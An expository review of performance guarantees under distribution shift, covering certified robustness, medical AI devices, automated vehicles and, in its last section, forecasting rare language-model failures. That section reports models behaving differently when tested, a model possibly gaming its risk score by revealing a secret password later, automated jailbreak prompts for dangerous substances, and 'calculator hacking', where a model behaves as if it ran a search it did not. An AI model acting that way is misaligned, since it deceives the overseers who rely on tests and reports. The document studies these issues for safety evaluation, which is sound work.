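Knowing what has changed can make it possible to set a useful limit on the field error. If the only difference between P and Q is the rise in dusk images from 10% to 40%, the density ratio never exceeds 4, however many pixels the images have. Multiplying the test error of 0.29% by 4 gives a limit of 1.16%, not far above the actual field error of 0.86%. More generally, D'Amour and colleagues point out that overlap in a few numbers is enough if those numbers account for the whole difference between the groups. Showing that they do requires information about airports and timetables that the images alone don't provide.

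Data can disprove a claimed B. If B is 5, no classifier can tell test images from field images with more than 90% accuracy on an equal mix of the two. A developer who claims B = 5 and then trains a classifier that is right 97% of the time has to withdraw the claim. Low accuracy doesn't confirm the claim, because an untested kind of input that makes up 0.1% of field images makes B infinite but raises the best possible accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points.

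### Choosing the radius of an uncertainty set

A guarantee over an uncertainty set replaces B with a radius, which someone has to choose. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, analyse this choice for models trained to do well on every distribution within a Wasserstein distance r of the data. Their bound on the extra loss in the field has one term proportional to the distance between Q and the edge of the set, and another that grows with r. If Q is at a distance of 0.3 from P, a radius of 0.1 leaves a distance of 0.2 unprotected. A radius of 1 covers the whole distance, but training for shifts that never happen makes the model less accurate.

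The classical rules for choosing r allow only for the difference between the sample and P, so they do not solve this problem. They would give a developer with unlimited test data a radius of zero, and therefore no protection against field conditions that differ from test conditions.

Li, Mao and colleagues therefore assume that some information about the shift comes from outside the data. If the developer knows the shift's size but not its direction, choosing a radius works well. If the developer knows the direction but badly underestimates the size, robust satisficing can do better. A retailer who knows that demand will increase, but not by how much, is in this position. Robust satisficing sets an acceptable average loss and limits how fast the loss can rise above that level as conditions move away from the data. The developer doesn't have to choose a radius during training, but still has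 to say how large the shift will be to get a number for the field error.

A sample of field inputs can show that a radius is too small but not that it is large enough. If a classifier separates test images from field images with 65% accuracy, the Hellinger distance between them is at least 0.21, which rules out a radius of 0.1. If the classifier only reaches 51%, a better one might still separate them much more accurately. The Hellinger certificate also covers inputs together with their correct answers, so unlabelled images can't give an upper limit on that distance.

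The assumed size of a shift can greatly affect the result. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives a driving example in which engineers calibrate a prediction range on traffic going straight and then use it for turning traffic. Allowing for the shift increases the range's radius from 20 metres to between 30 and 37, depending on the method and the assumed shift. The researchers could check which allowances were sufficient because they had recordings of turning traffic. A developer who has such recordings before release may do better to calibrate on them.

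### The cost of conditions that have not arrived yet

Sometimes the developer knows what the other conditions look like but not when they will occur. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, a preprint from June by an independent researcher, models the field as switching at random between a calm regime and a crisis regime. If the crisis share is π in the training data and p in the future, then

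future error − error on the training mix = (p − π) × (error in crisis − error in calm).

For the camera system, with dusk as the crisis, this is (0.4 − 0.1) × (2% − 0.1%), or 0.57 percentage points. The identity separates what developers can improve from what depends on the world.

Poudel derives a minimum loss that applies when the training data contain no crisis, however much calm data they include. Suppose fog will make up 10% of the field, the developer has never seen a foggy image, and each image has two possible answers. In the worst case, no method does better than guessing, which gets half the foggy images wrong and so adds 5 percentage points of error. The paper states a penalty of p × ½·d, where p is the crisis share of the field and d is the paper's measure of discrepancy. That would be 10 points if fog is easy to recognise. But by the paper's own definitions, the discrepancy in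 the proof's construction is twice what the proof says it is, so the argument supports only half of the stated penalty.

Poudel also claims that any certificate that has to hold for every plausible future must exceed the measured error by about |p − π| × ½·d, apart from sampling allowances. For the camera, with daylight and dusk perfectly distinguishable, that would be 30 percentage points. This can't be right for every component, because the identity above gives an increase of only 0.57 points once the developer has measured the error at dusk. The claim is reasonable when there are no labelled tests. If dusk images were missing from the test and made up 30% of the field, a certificate would have to allow 30 points for them. A few thousand labelled dusk images therefore remove almost all of that allowance.

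The paper's empirical part uses 25 years of prices for ten stock indices. Poudel trained models on eight years at a time to predict whether an index would rise the next day, then tested them on the following two years. The calm and crisis regimes were easy to tell apart, with an estimated ½·d of 0.93 out of 1. When the predicted penalty was calculated from the crisis share that actually occurred, its correlation with the change in error was 0.73. When the crisis share was instead estimated from the training years, the correlation was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero.

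The high separation is to be expected, because the method that labelled the regimes and the classifier that separated them both used volatility. The correlation of 0.73 is also partly arithmetic, since the difference in crisis share appears in both quantities. The failed forecast used the probability of entering a crisis the next day as a proxy for the share of crisis days over two years, and a better forecast might have been more accurate. Still, the experiment illustrates that recognising a regime gives no information about when it will return. How often a system will operate at dusk is easier to predict than a stock market crash, because airlines publish timetables.

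### Weather, feedback and attackers

How much anyone can know about field conditions before release depends on what produces those conditions. The sources differ so much that an argument that is sound for one can be wrong for another.

The component has little effect on seasons, weather or timetables, so records from before its release are evidence about field conditions. An airline with ten years of records can estimate the share of landings that happen at dusk and how much that share varies. Nobody chooses natural conditions to make a model fail, although they can coincide with its mistakes, as dusk does for the camera. These are reasons to use operational profiles and operational design domains, with an uncertainty set for the variation within each condition. Records are a poor guide to conditions that occur once in a generation, and they go out of date as the climate warms.

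When a component changes its own surroundings, as the grid controllers in Manoharan's work do, records collected before release no longer describe field conditions. A hospital risk score can have the same effect. If doctors treat the patients it flags, fewer of them fall ill, and the correct prediction changes for the inputs on which the score was most useful. A simulator can give a first estimate of such effects, but it has to model how doctors respond. This difficulty is a reason to release the component in stages and audit its live decisions.

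When an attacker chooses the inputs, how often an input appears in testing no longer indicates how often it will appear in the field. A component that fails on one input in a million looks excellent in any test, but an attacker who finds that input can submit it every time. The density ratio is then a million, and the upper limit on the field failure rate is 100%. New attacks have repeatedly broken existing defences, which suggests that past attacks are weak evidence about future ones. A developer may be able to establish limits on what an attacker can do, such as how much of a road sign a sticker can cover. A guarantee for every input within those limits is the natural choice, because an average over past inputs gives little protection.

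Poudel lists disease cycles, attacks on computer networks and changing weather as examples of the same kind of switching between regimes. But attackers choose when to strike and are more likely to strike when the defence is weak, so a switching probability estimated from quiet years doesn't describe their behaviour.

This explains why people who work on these problems often misunderstand each other. An engineer with ten years of weather records sees a refusal to estimate Q as a refusal to use good data, while a security researcher sees an operational profile as a prediction of what an opponent will do. Both are right about the field they have in mind. The impossibility theorems cause a similar misunderstanding because their proofs use correct answers chosen to defeat whatever method the developer has picked. That is a fair assumption about an opponent but a very pessimistic one about the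 weather.

A single component may face all of these at once. The camera system flies through weather that it can't influence, it may change how pilots approach the runway, and somebody on the ground may point a laser at it. A developer should state a separate claim for each, with its own evidence, because a single figure for "robustness in the field" would not show which of them it covers.

### Observations that would decide a particular case

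For a given component, measurements can help resolve much of this disagreement. Existing records from several sites and years are the easiest evidence to obtain. If dusk images stayed between 5% and 18% of the total at every airline over ten winters, a forecast that they will remain below the 21% limit is credible, and a profile is enough. If one airline went from 10% to 40% in a single season, the regulator should require the component to meet its target in each condition separately.

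The developer can next use unlabelled images from the intended field. If a classifier can separate them from the test images almost perfectly, the developer can't justify a small B or a small Hellinger radius, and has to identify what changed and either certify against that change or test under the new conditions. If the classifier separates them poorly and a search of 30,000 images finds nothing unfamiliar, the test data are probably close enough to the field data for the common conditions.

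The developer needs labelled field images, though only a modest number, to estimate λ and detect changes in the correct answers. Based on the test results, the developer should expect about 20 errors on 1,000 independent dusk images, with a standard deviation of 4.4. If the field sample contains 40, something within the dusk condition has changed, and the developer should not rely on any guarantee that assumes otherwise.

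Engineers can detect feedback in a staged release by comparing images and outcomes from flights on which the component runs without control with those from flights on which it has control. If there is a clear difference, evidence from the flights without control doesn't carry over to live use, and live audits have to replace it. For attacks, the useful evidence comes from a serious attempt by people who know the model and have a real attacker's access. If they succeed with changes that an attacker could make in practice, a low average failure rate doesn't justify approving the component where someone would benefit from its failure.

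## What experiments and field records show

Researchers can alter test images in known ways and repeat the certification. This lets them control the shift, but the changes are usually artificial. Hospitals can compare a device's results with the figures its developer published. These field records reflect real changes but seldom show which one caused a failure.

### Certificates under fog and frost

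Sun and colleagues appear to have run the first test of certified defences on corrupted images. They compared three ways of training a classifier for randomized smoothing. The simplest adds Gaussian noise to the training images. SmoothAdv combines the noise with adversarial training, and MACER rewards larger certified radii. They tested the classifiers on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity.

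The corruptions were sorted by spatial frequency, which is how quickly a change varies across the image. Noise, pixelation and JPEG compression affect neighbouring pixels differently, so they have a high frequency. Blur and elastic distortion have a middle frequency. Fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast change large areas together, so they have a low frequency.

All three methods did much worse as the frequency fell. At the highest severity, the average certified radius was smaller than on clean images by up to 54% according to the preprint's text and up to 56% according to a caption. The published version, *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues), gives 54.0% in both places. The table shows average radii for the simplest training method and for the remedy the paper proposes.

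| Images and training method | Clean | High frequency | Middle frequency | Low frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise only | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| CIFAR-10, remedy | 0.535 | 0.521 | 0.473 | 0.384 |
| ImageNet, noise only | 0.600 | 0.385 | 0.228 | 0.155 |
| ImageNet, remedy | 0.750 | 0.567 | 0.387 | 0.239 |

The proof held for every foggy image, but the certified radius was often smaller. The average radius also fell because the classifier made more mistakes, which count as a radius of zero.

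*Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) reports both average radius and accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, which makes it possible to separate the effect of smaller radii from that of new mistakes. For a classifier trained with noise only, the average radius fell 24%, from 0.392 at the mildest severity to 0.298 at the worst, and accuracy fell from 68.6% to 59.6%. Dividing radius by accuracy gives the average radius among correctly classified images, which fell from 0.571 to 0.500. So about half of the decline in average radius came from smaller radii and half from new mistakes. For SmoothAdv, new mistakes account for more than three quarters of the decline. An operator would notice the smaller radii but not the new mistakes.

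*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues against judging models by their average certified radius. One problem is that an average of 0.4 can mean a radius of 0.4 for every image, or 0.8 for half of them and 0 for the rest, which the model misclassifies. Researchers should report accuracy alongside the average.

Sun and colleagues attribute the weakness to the training noise. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, but natural images have very little high-frequency content. The noise is therefore strongest relative to the image in the fine detail, and the classifier learns to handle mostly that kind of disturbance. To check this, they added a single-frequency pattern to each image, always of size 4 in pixel distance. The average radius stayed below 0.3 for low and middle frequencies and was much larger for high ones.

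Classifiers trained for robustness without certificates kept a high accuracy on the foggy images, so the images were not simply too hard to recognise. The published version adds that certificates from interval bound propagation have the same weakness. A program generated the fog in these tests, so the figures don't measure how large the loss would be in real fog.

The remedy, called FourierMix, varies all frequencies of the training images in proportion to their natural strength. A second part of the method penalises the classifier when its predictions differ between versions of the same image. Together they raised the average radius over all corruptions from 0.363 to 0.460 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.256 to 0.397 on ImageNet. But an older consistency penalty, used with noise alone, already reached 0.439 and 0.395, so nearly all of the gain on ImageNet came from consistency. Even with both parts,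 low-frequency corruptions reduced the ImageNet radius by 68%, and Sun and colleagues call closing this gap an open problem. *Confidence-aware Training* reports that its method had the best average radius and accuracy of those compared on CIFAR-10-C.

The choice of corruptions also affects which remedy looks better. AutoAugment, an earlier method of varying training images, gave an average radius of 0.372 on CIFAR-10-C, slightly better than the 0.363 for noise alone. On a second collection of corruptions it gave 0.304, slightly worse than the 0.314 for noise alone. Sun and colleagues think this is mainly because AutoAugment's variations overlap with the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. A developer who trains and tests on similar simulated fog could be misled in the same way.

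### Selective prediction when the requests change

A selective predictor answers only when its confidence score is above a threshold and otherwise hands the case to a person. Its precision is the share of its answers that are correct, and its coverage is the share of cases it answers. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, certify precision on fresh labelled examples. As in Manoharan's audit, they move the threshold step by step until a value fails, then keep the last value that passed.

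Priye and colleagues tested distribution shift on CLINC150, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant. A classifier has to recognise what the user wants, but some requests are out of scope, meaning they match none of the known intentions. Out-of-scope requests make up 6.25% of the team's evaluation pool and 18.18% of the dataset's official test set. The team trained five classifiers, split the data 30 times for each, and tried eleven artificial shifts. The target was a precision of 90%.

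When out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, precision at the old threshold was 75.3%, so about one answer in four was wrong instead of at most one in ten. The certificate was still correct for the distribution Priye and colleagues had issued it for.

They fixed this by discarding labelled in-scope examples at random until the sample had the new mix, then certifying again. Precision rose to 93.5%, but coverage was only 45.5%. When 6.25% of the original sample is out of scope, this procedure keeps all of those examples and about 16% of the others, leaving about a fifth of the sample. The smaller sample and the harder mix both raise the threshold.

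The repair also requires knowing the exact mix. When Priye and colleagues had to estimate the mix from the inputs, coverage was better, at 68.7%, but precision missed the target, at 86.7%. Weighted conformal prediction has the same weakness.

One experiment simulated conditional shift by leaving the requests unchanged and turning some confident, correct answers into errors. Reweighting can't help here because no input has become more or less common. When 5% of these answers were changed, certifying again with new labels gave a precision of 91.3% at a coverage of 51.7%. At 10%, no threshold passed in any of the trials. This is expected because when one confident answer in ten is wrong, a stricter threshold can't bring the error rate comfortably below 10%.

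Monitoring was slow to detect such changes. The monitor had labels for 5% of the traffic and checked two signals at 40 points. It detected a conditional shift of 2.5% within 2,000 probes 11.3% of the time. If each probe is one request, the monitor had about 100 labels by then, and the shift would have added only two or three errors to them, which is hard for almost any monitor to distinguish from chance. Labelling more of the traffic would help but take more work.

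The researchers constructed the shifts in these experiments, so the results show how much harm a shift of a given kind and size can do, but not how often one occurs with real assistants.

Priye and colleagues also calculated how much data certification requires, which matters if a regulator wants the target met separately in every condition. If the limit is a 10% error rate and the true rate is 5%, a developer needs 179 labelled examples that the system answered for an 80% chance of certifying a single group with 95% confidence. Certifying 50 groups at once takes 450 examples in each, or 22,500 in total. If the true error rate is 9%, certifying the 50 groups takes 13,407 examples in each, or about 670,000 in total. A component that only just meets its target in every condition may therefore be impossible to certify for each one.

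### When better test scores mean better field scores

A component may perform worse in the field than its certificate states, but a buyer choosing between two components only needs to know which will do better there. Early evidence suggested that ordinary test scores were a good guide to this. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new ImageNet test set, ImageNet-V2, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that had done better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too.

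WILDS, published in 2021, extended such tests to real shifts, including tissue slides from new hospitals and wildlife photographs from new camera locations. In the same year, John Miller and colleagues found that on many datasets, a model's field accuracy rises almost linearly with its test accuracy when both scales are transformed. This pattern, called "accuracy on the line", supports choosing the model with the best test score, but predicting that model's field accuracy requires labelled field data to locate the line.

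The pattern can also hide large groups of cases on which models with higher test accuracy do worse in the field. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained hundreds or thousands of models for each task and recorded which field examples each model got right. They then used a search program to look for the subset of examples on which test and field accuracy had the most negative correlation. The table gives, for each task, the largest subset they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or below.

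| Task and change of conditions | Models | Field examples | Largest subset with a reversed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments about other demographic groups | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tissue slides from hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Tissue slides from hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
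| Photographs from another collection | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Wildlife at a new camera location | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Sketches instead of photographs and paintings | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation between test and field accuracy was 0.86 over all field images and −0.60 over the subset of 55,000. The signs differ because the remaining images shift the average in the opposite direction. Suppose one model is one percentage point worse than another on 77% of images and ten points better on the other 23%. It is about 1.5 points better overall, but the worse choice for most patients.

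The likely cause is a spurious correlation, a feature that helps in the test but misleads in the field. In the wildlife task, the training photographs typically show animals in the centre of the frame in daylight. The subset contains partly hidden animals and infrared pictures. A model that relies on daylight scenes can gain accuracy in the test but lose it on these pictures.

A search through enough subsets will find a strange one by luck, so Salaudeen and colleagues selected the subset with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost none. The reversal is therefore a real property of the selected images. But the search needs labelled field data, so a developer without such data couldn't run it before release. The search is also designed to find the largest reversal,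 so the 77% shows how much an average can hide, not what a typical hospital should expect.

Sources differ in how strongly they state the result. The preprint's abstract calls the positive correlation "often" an artifact of averaging, while the published abstract of Salaudeen and colleagues says it "can be" one. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. A correlation of −0.60 allows many exceptions, so it does not justify buyers choosing the model with the lowest score.

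*ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods that estimate field accuracy from unlabelled field data and finds that they, too, fail when the field contains subgroups defined by a strong spurious correlation. The methods ranked accuracy fairly well on subgroups without such a correlation, which were single categories of the sketches dataset. The average rank correlation over five methods was between 0.64 and 0.79, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. An operator who relies on these methods therefore has to know that no such correlation is present, and unlabelled inputs alone are unlikely to reveal this.

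Developers can try to remove a spurious correlation if they have examples that break it, such as infrared pictures of the right animals, but such examples are often scarce. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), all but one of the datasets had only two examples in each minority group, and scores on the validation data, which developers use to choose between versions, were well above the final test scores. Chance can explain part of this gap. A model that is right half the time has a 25% chance of getting both examples right. If a developer tries ten such models, there is a 94% chance that at least one will get both right and look perfect on the minority group.

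### Medical devices in use

The records company Epic supplied hospitals across the United States with a warning score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the best-known comparison of published and field figures in medicine, Andrew Wong and colleagues checked the score in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine.

Wong and colleagues measured how often Epic's sepsis score ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. This measure is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but they found 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the score raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays and missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

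The sample was large but came from a single hospital system. Part of the difference may come from how each side defined a case of sepsis rather than from differences between patients. The comparison is also with the developer's own figures, not with evidence from an approval.

Direct comparisons for approved devices are harder to find. IDx-DR was the first device the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared to diagnose eye damage from diabetes autonomously. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* reports that the device's approval trial covered 900 people at 10 primary-care sites. The device detected 87.2% of cases and gave a correct negative result to 90.7% of people without the condition. The trial setting was a good one for an approval figure because it was where doctors would use the device.

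*AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviews two studies of AI for the same disease in which detection rates ranged from 63% to 96%. It attributes the variation to image quality and to pictures that the software couldn't grade. This cause is relevant to any such device, though the range is not a field result for IDx-DR. If software detects 90% of cases in gradable pictures and a fifth of the pictures are ungradable, it finds 72% of all cases. A trial with trained photographers and good cameras could report 90% for software that finds only 72% of cases in a busy clinic.

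*A Systematic Review* of AI for detecting lung nodules includes a 2023 study that compared Samsung's chest X-ray software with radiologists' reports in a real-world group of patients. The software found 54.5% of suspicious nodules, while the radiologists had found 80.0%. Only 5.5% of the software's positive results were correct, compared with 35.7% of the radiologists'.

The figure of 5.5% is so low in large part because nodules were rare. The published rates imply that about 2% of the patients had one. If half of them had, 76% of the same software's positive results would have been correct. Label shift had the same effect in the runway alarm example. The lower detection rate is more serious, because rarity doesn't explain it and the radiologists did better on the same patients.

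The review also covers a Japanese product that detected tumours in 90 of 174 patients (52%). It detected none of the tumours up to 10 mm across and more than 83% of those measuring at least 21 mm. A hospital that sees mostly large tumours would therefore report a very different detection rate for the same software than a screening programme looking for small ones.

Differences in equipment can affect performance as much as differences in patients. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* compares an algorithm with the usual practice of two readers and a conference, using breast X-rays from three manufacturers' machines. Across all machines, the algorithm detected 4.90 cancers per 1,000 examinations and the readers detected 5.07. With a separate threshold for each manufacturer, the algorithm detected 4.97 per 1,000 on Siemens and GE machines, compared with 4.85 for the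 readers. On Philips machines, the algorithm detected 4.68.

The published rates and confidence intervals imply that about 5,800 of the roughly 23,000 examinations came from Philips machines, and that the algorithm found about 27 cancers in them and the readers about 33. On the other machines, the algorithm found about 85 and the readers about 83. The totals, 112 and 116, hide this difference between machines. But the gap on Philips machines is only about six cancers, and the confidence interval for the algorithm's detection rate there runs from 3.09 to 6.81 per 1,000. The study was also retrospective, so it shows what the algorithm would have flagged but not how radiologists would have acted on its advice.

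For many approved devices, nobody outside the company and the regulator can compare performance in the field with performance at approval, because the public record contains no figure for the latter. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* examined the records of 903 devices. Of these, 505 included a clinical performance study, 218 reported that there had been none, and 180 had no information either way. Of the 505 studies, 41 were prospective, meaning that researchers planned them before collecting the results, 12 were randomized trials, and 259 had no design specified in the record. Only 145 gave separate information on men and women, and 117 on age groups.

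The number of cleared devices has since grown to 1,357. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that the FDA's usual route requires a manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. A gap in the evidence for one device can therefore carry over to later devices in the chain. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* also concludes that clearance certifies this equivalence and "not clinical benefit". Manufacturers may have given the FDA more evidence than the public summaries contain, so a summary that reports no testing does not prove that the device was untested. But without published results, a hospital cannot check whether its own are worse than those at clearance.

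The published comparisons are also a biased sample. A hospital that finds a device missing two thirds of its cases has much more reason to publish than one that finds no change. Suppose 100 hospitals check a device and 10 find a serious decline. If all 10 publish, but only one in ten of the others does, 10 of the 19 published studies will report a serious decline, although only 10% of the hospitals found one. Developers have the opposite incentive, so their own studies may be biased the other way. Measuring how often approved devices get worse in use would require results from every site, or from a random sample of sites chosen in advance.

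### Automated vehicles on public roads

Compulsory reporting removes some of this selection. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, requires specified companies to report qualifying crashes involving automated driving systems. The reports are useful for spotting hazards, but Lin and colleagues list several reasons why they don't give a crash rate. Early reports may be incomplete or unverified, several reports can describe the same crash, and some companies have better access to crash information than others. The reports also don't include the distance each fleet drove.

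California has required companies that test automated vehicles to report their mileage and their disengagements, in which the automated system gives up control. Disengagements can therefore be counted per mile, but each company chooses its own vehicles and routes. A company that tests in quiet suburbs may report fewer disengagements per mile than one that tests in a city centre, even if its system is worse. Earlier reports also left out driving on private roads and some driving outside California. The state has since changed its rules, so changes in the figures over time may reflect the new reporting requirements.

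Studies that relate crashes to distance are more informative. Lin and colleagues describe one by Kusano and colleagues, who compared the crash rate over 7.14 million miles of driverless Waymo travel with benchmarks for human drivers. Such benchmarks have to match the streets, weather and traffic in which the cars operate. If Waymo's cars avoid motorways, for example, the human crash rate should exclude motorways too.

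The distance driven also determines which kinds of crash the study can measure. A kind of crash that humans have three times per million miles would occur about 21 times in 7.14 million miles, so a large improvement would be visible. Fatal crashes are far too rare to measure over this distance. A fleet that averaged one per 100 million miles would have a 93% chance of recording none in the study.

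The comparison relies on mileage records from Waymo, which has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues don't see this as a reason to reject such studies, but they ask for transparent methods and, where feasible, independent replication. Regulators could make replication easier by requiring companies to report miles by road type and weather along with their crashes. Outside researchers could then calculate a crash rate for each condition and reweight the rates for a different city or season.

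## Language models and the gap between tests and use

A breakdown of miles driven by road type and weather describes a car's field conditions fairly well. No comparable breakdown exists for a general-purpose language model, a program that generates text in reply to a prompt. People use one to check a contract, write code or ask about an illness, and it may also receive web pages, files and the output of other programs. Its field distribution Q covers whatever users and tools send it.

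The developer of a language model can name its intended uses but can't declare its whole domain, which the makers of a landing aid try to do. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ prompts of 20 words, and although most are nonsense, nobody can list the rest. Q also changes in response to the model. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that users adapt to earlier answers, tools create feedback loops, and the sources a model searches keep changing.

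Language models are also used so heavily that failures too rare to appear in any test will occur in use. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, imagine that one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. By the 3/n rule, a test of a million prompts with no failures still allows for 30,000 failures in ten billion.

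Finally, a language model may behave differently when it is tested, because the wording or format of a prompt can reveal that it is a test. Testing is then itself a source of distribution shift, which is not the case for a runway detector, whose answers don't change because it is being tested.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce 999 refusals and one harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how close each test prompt comes to causing a failure by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour. A test of 1,000 prompts gives 1,000 probabilities, even if it produces no failures.

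The method converts each prompt's elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). It plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed them, then fits a straight line and extends it. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The exponent shrinks in size from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. A straight line on this scale means that it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts should therefore produce the behaviour about 0.6% of the time, the worst of 100,000 about 2%, and the worst of a million about 5%.

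Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used an automated attacker to generate 100,000 prompts for each substance. They then made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results from much larger samples. The table shows the forecasts' average errors, converted into factors. The simpler method assumes all the scores follow a normal distribution.

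| Quantity | Average error of the forecast | Average error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen elicitation probability | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 prompts | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |

Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so a minority of very large errors must account for much of the average error. These errors were probably on tiny probabilities, since forecast and actual probabilities differed by less than two percentage points on average. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and this happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

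Most of these experiments measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword. A smaller experiment sampled whole replies and counted those that contained the keyword. Its average forecast error was only a factor of 1.5, and 75% of the time the forecast correctly predicted when the highest probability would exceed one half.

Jones and colleagues assume throughout that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. They use a small sample from that distribution to forecast results for a large one, and leave shifts between test and deployment distributions to later work. They add that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

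### When the sample lacks a rare kind of prompt

The forecast can fail even if P and Q are the same. Schwarzer and Niekum built a game in which a model's instructions contain a secret password and the prompts try to extract it. A program had optimised 0.32% of the prompts to break the model. A sample of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the sample contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast is too low.

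Schwarzer and Niekum took real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one case, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high, probably because their prompts for each substance all came from one automated attacker, whereas real users write many kinds of prompt.

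Worst-case errors are even harder to bound when the test and deployment distributions differ. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in Wasserstein distance and still have very different worst cases if the deployment is large enough. A guarantee over an uncertainty set limits the average error, so even with a very small radius it gives little protection against the worst prompt in ten billion.

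They address this by changing the model so that the forecast becomes more accurate. Fine-tuning reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password game. A version that changes the model as little as possible reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They warn that a model might lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply.

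Other researchers avoid extrapolation by making rare failures more common and then correcting for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this for a single prompt by sampling from an unsafe version of the model and reweighting the replies. With 500 samples, this method can estimate a failure probability of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no failures 95% of the time.

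In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) vary the prompts instead. Their program turns random numbers into strings of words, then uses a form of multilevel splitting, which Li, Zhao and colleagues used on handwritten characters, to find the strings that produce the most extreme replies. The method needs as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often a model produces extremely long replies. But the estimate applies to prompts made from random numbers, which users are unlikely to type. The results are more useful for comparing models, and Eshra and colleagues describe them as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

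### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an earlier model already in service has a sample of real prompts on which to test a new one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes conversations with the old model, removes identifying information and cuts each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then writes the next reply, and an automated grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast of the new model's rate after release, which the same grader later measures.

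Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, the replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

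The replay did less well against a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replay did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but was no better on average. Many rates had hardly changed between the two models, which favours the simple forecast. The replay did better on 8 of the 11 rates that had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment, so that a change in what users ask could not explain any remaining error. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product, such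 as how tools responded. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

This is encouraging, because engineers can improve the replay software but can't control what people will ask. But the result covers only successive versions of one chat product over a few months. Williams and colleagues warn that it isn't evidence of robustness to a sudden, large change in what a model can do, such as access to new tools, because old conversations contain no requests that depend on them. The sample also leaves out business customers, outside software that calls the model, conversations with attached files and users who don't share their data.

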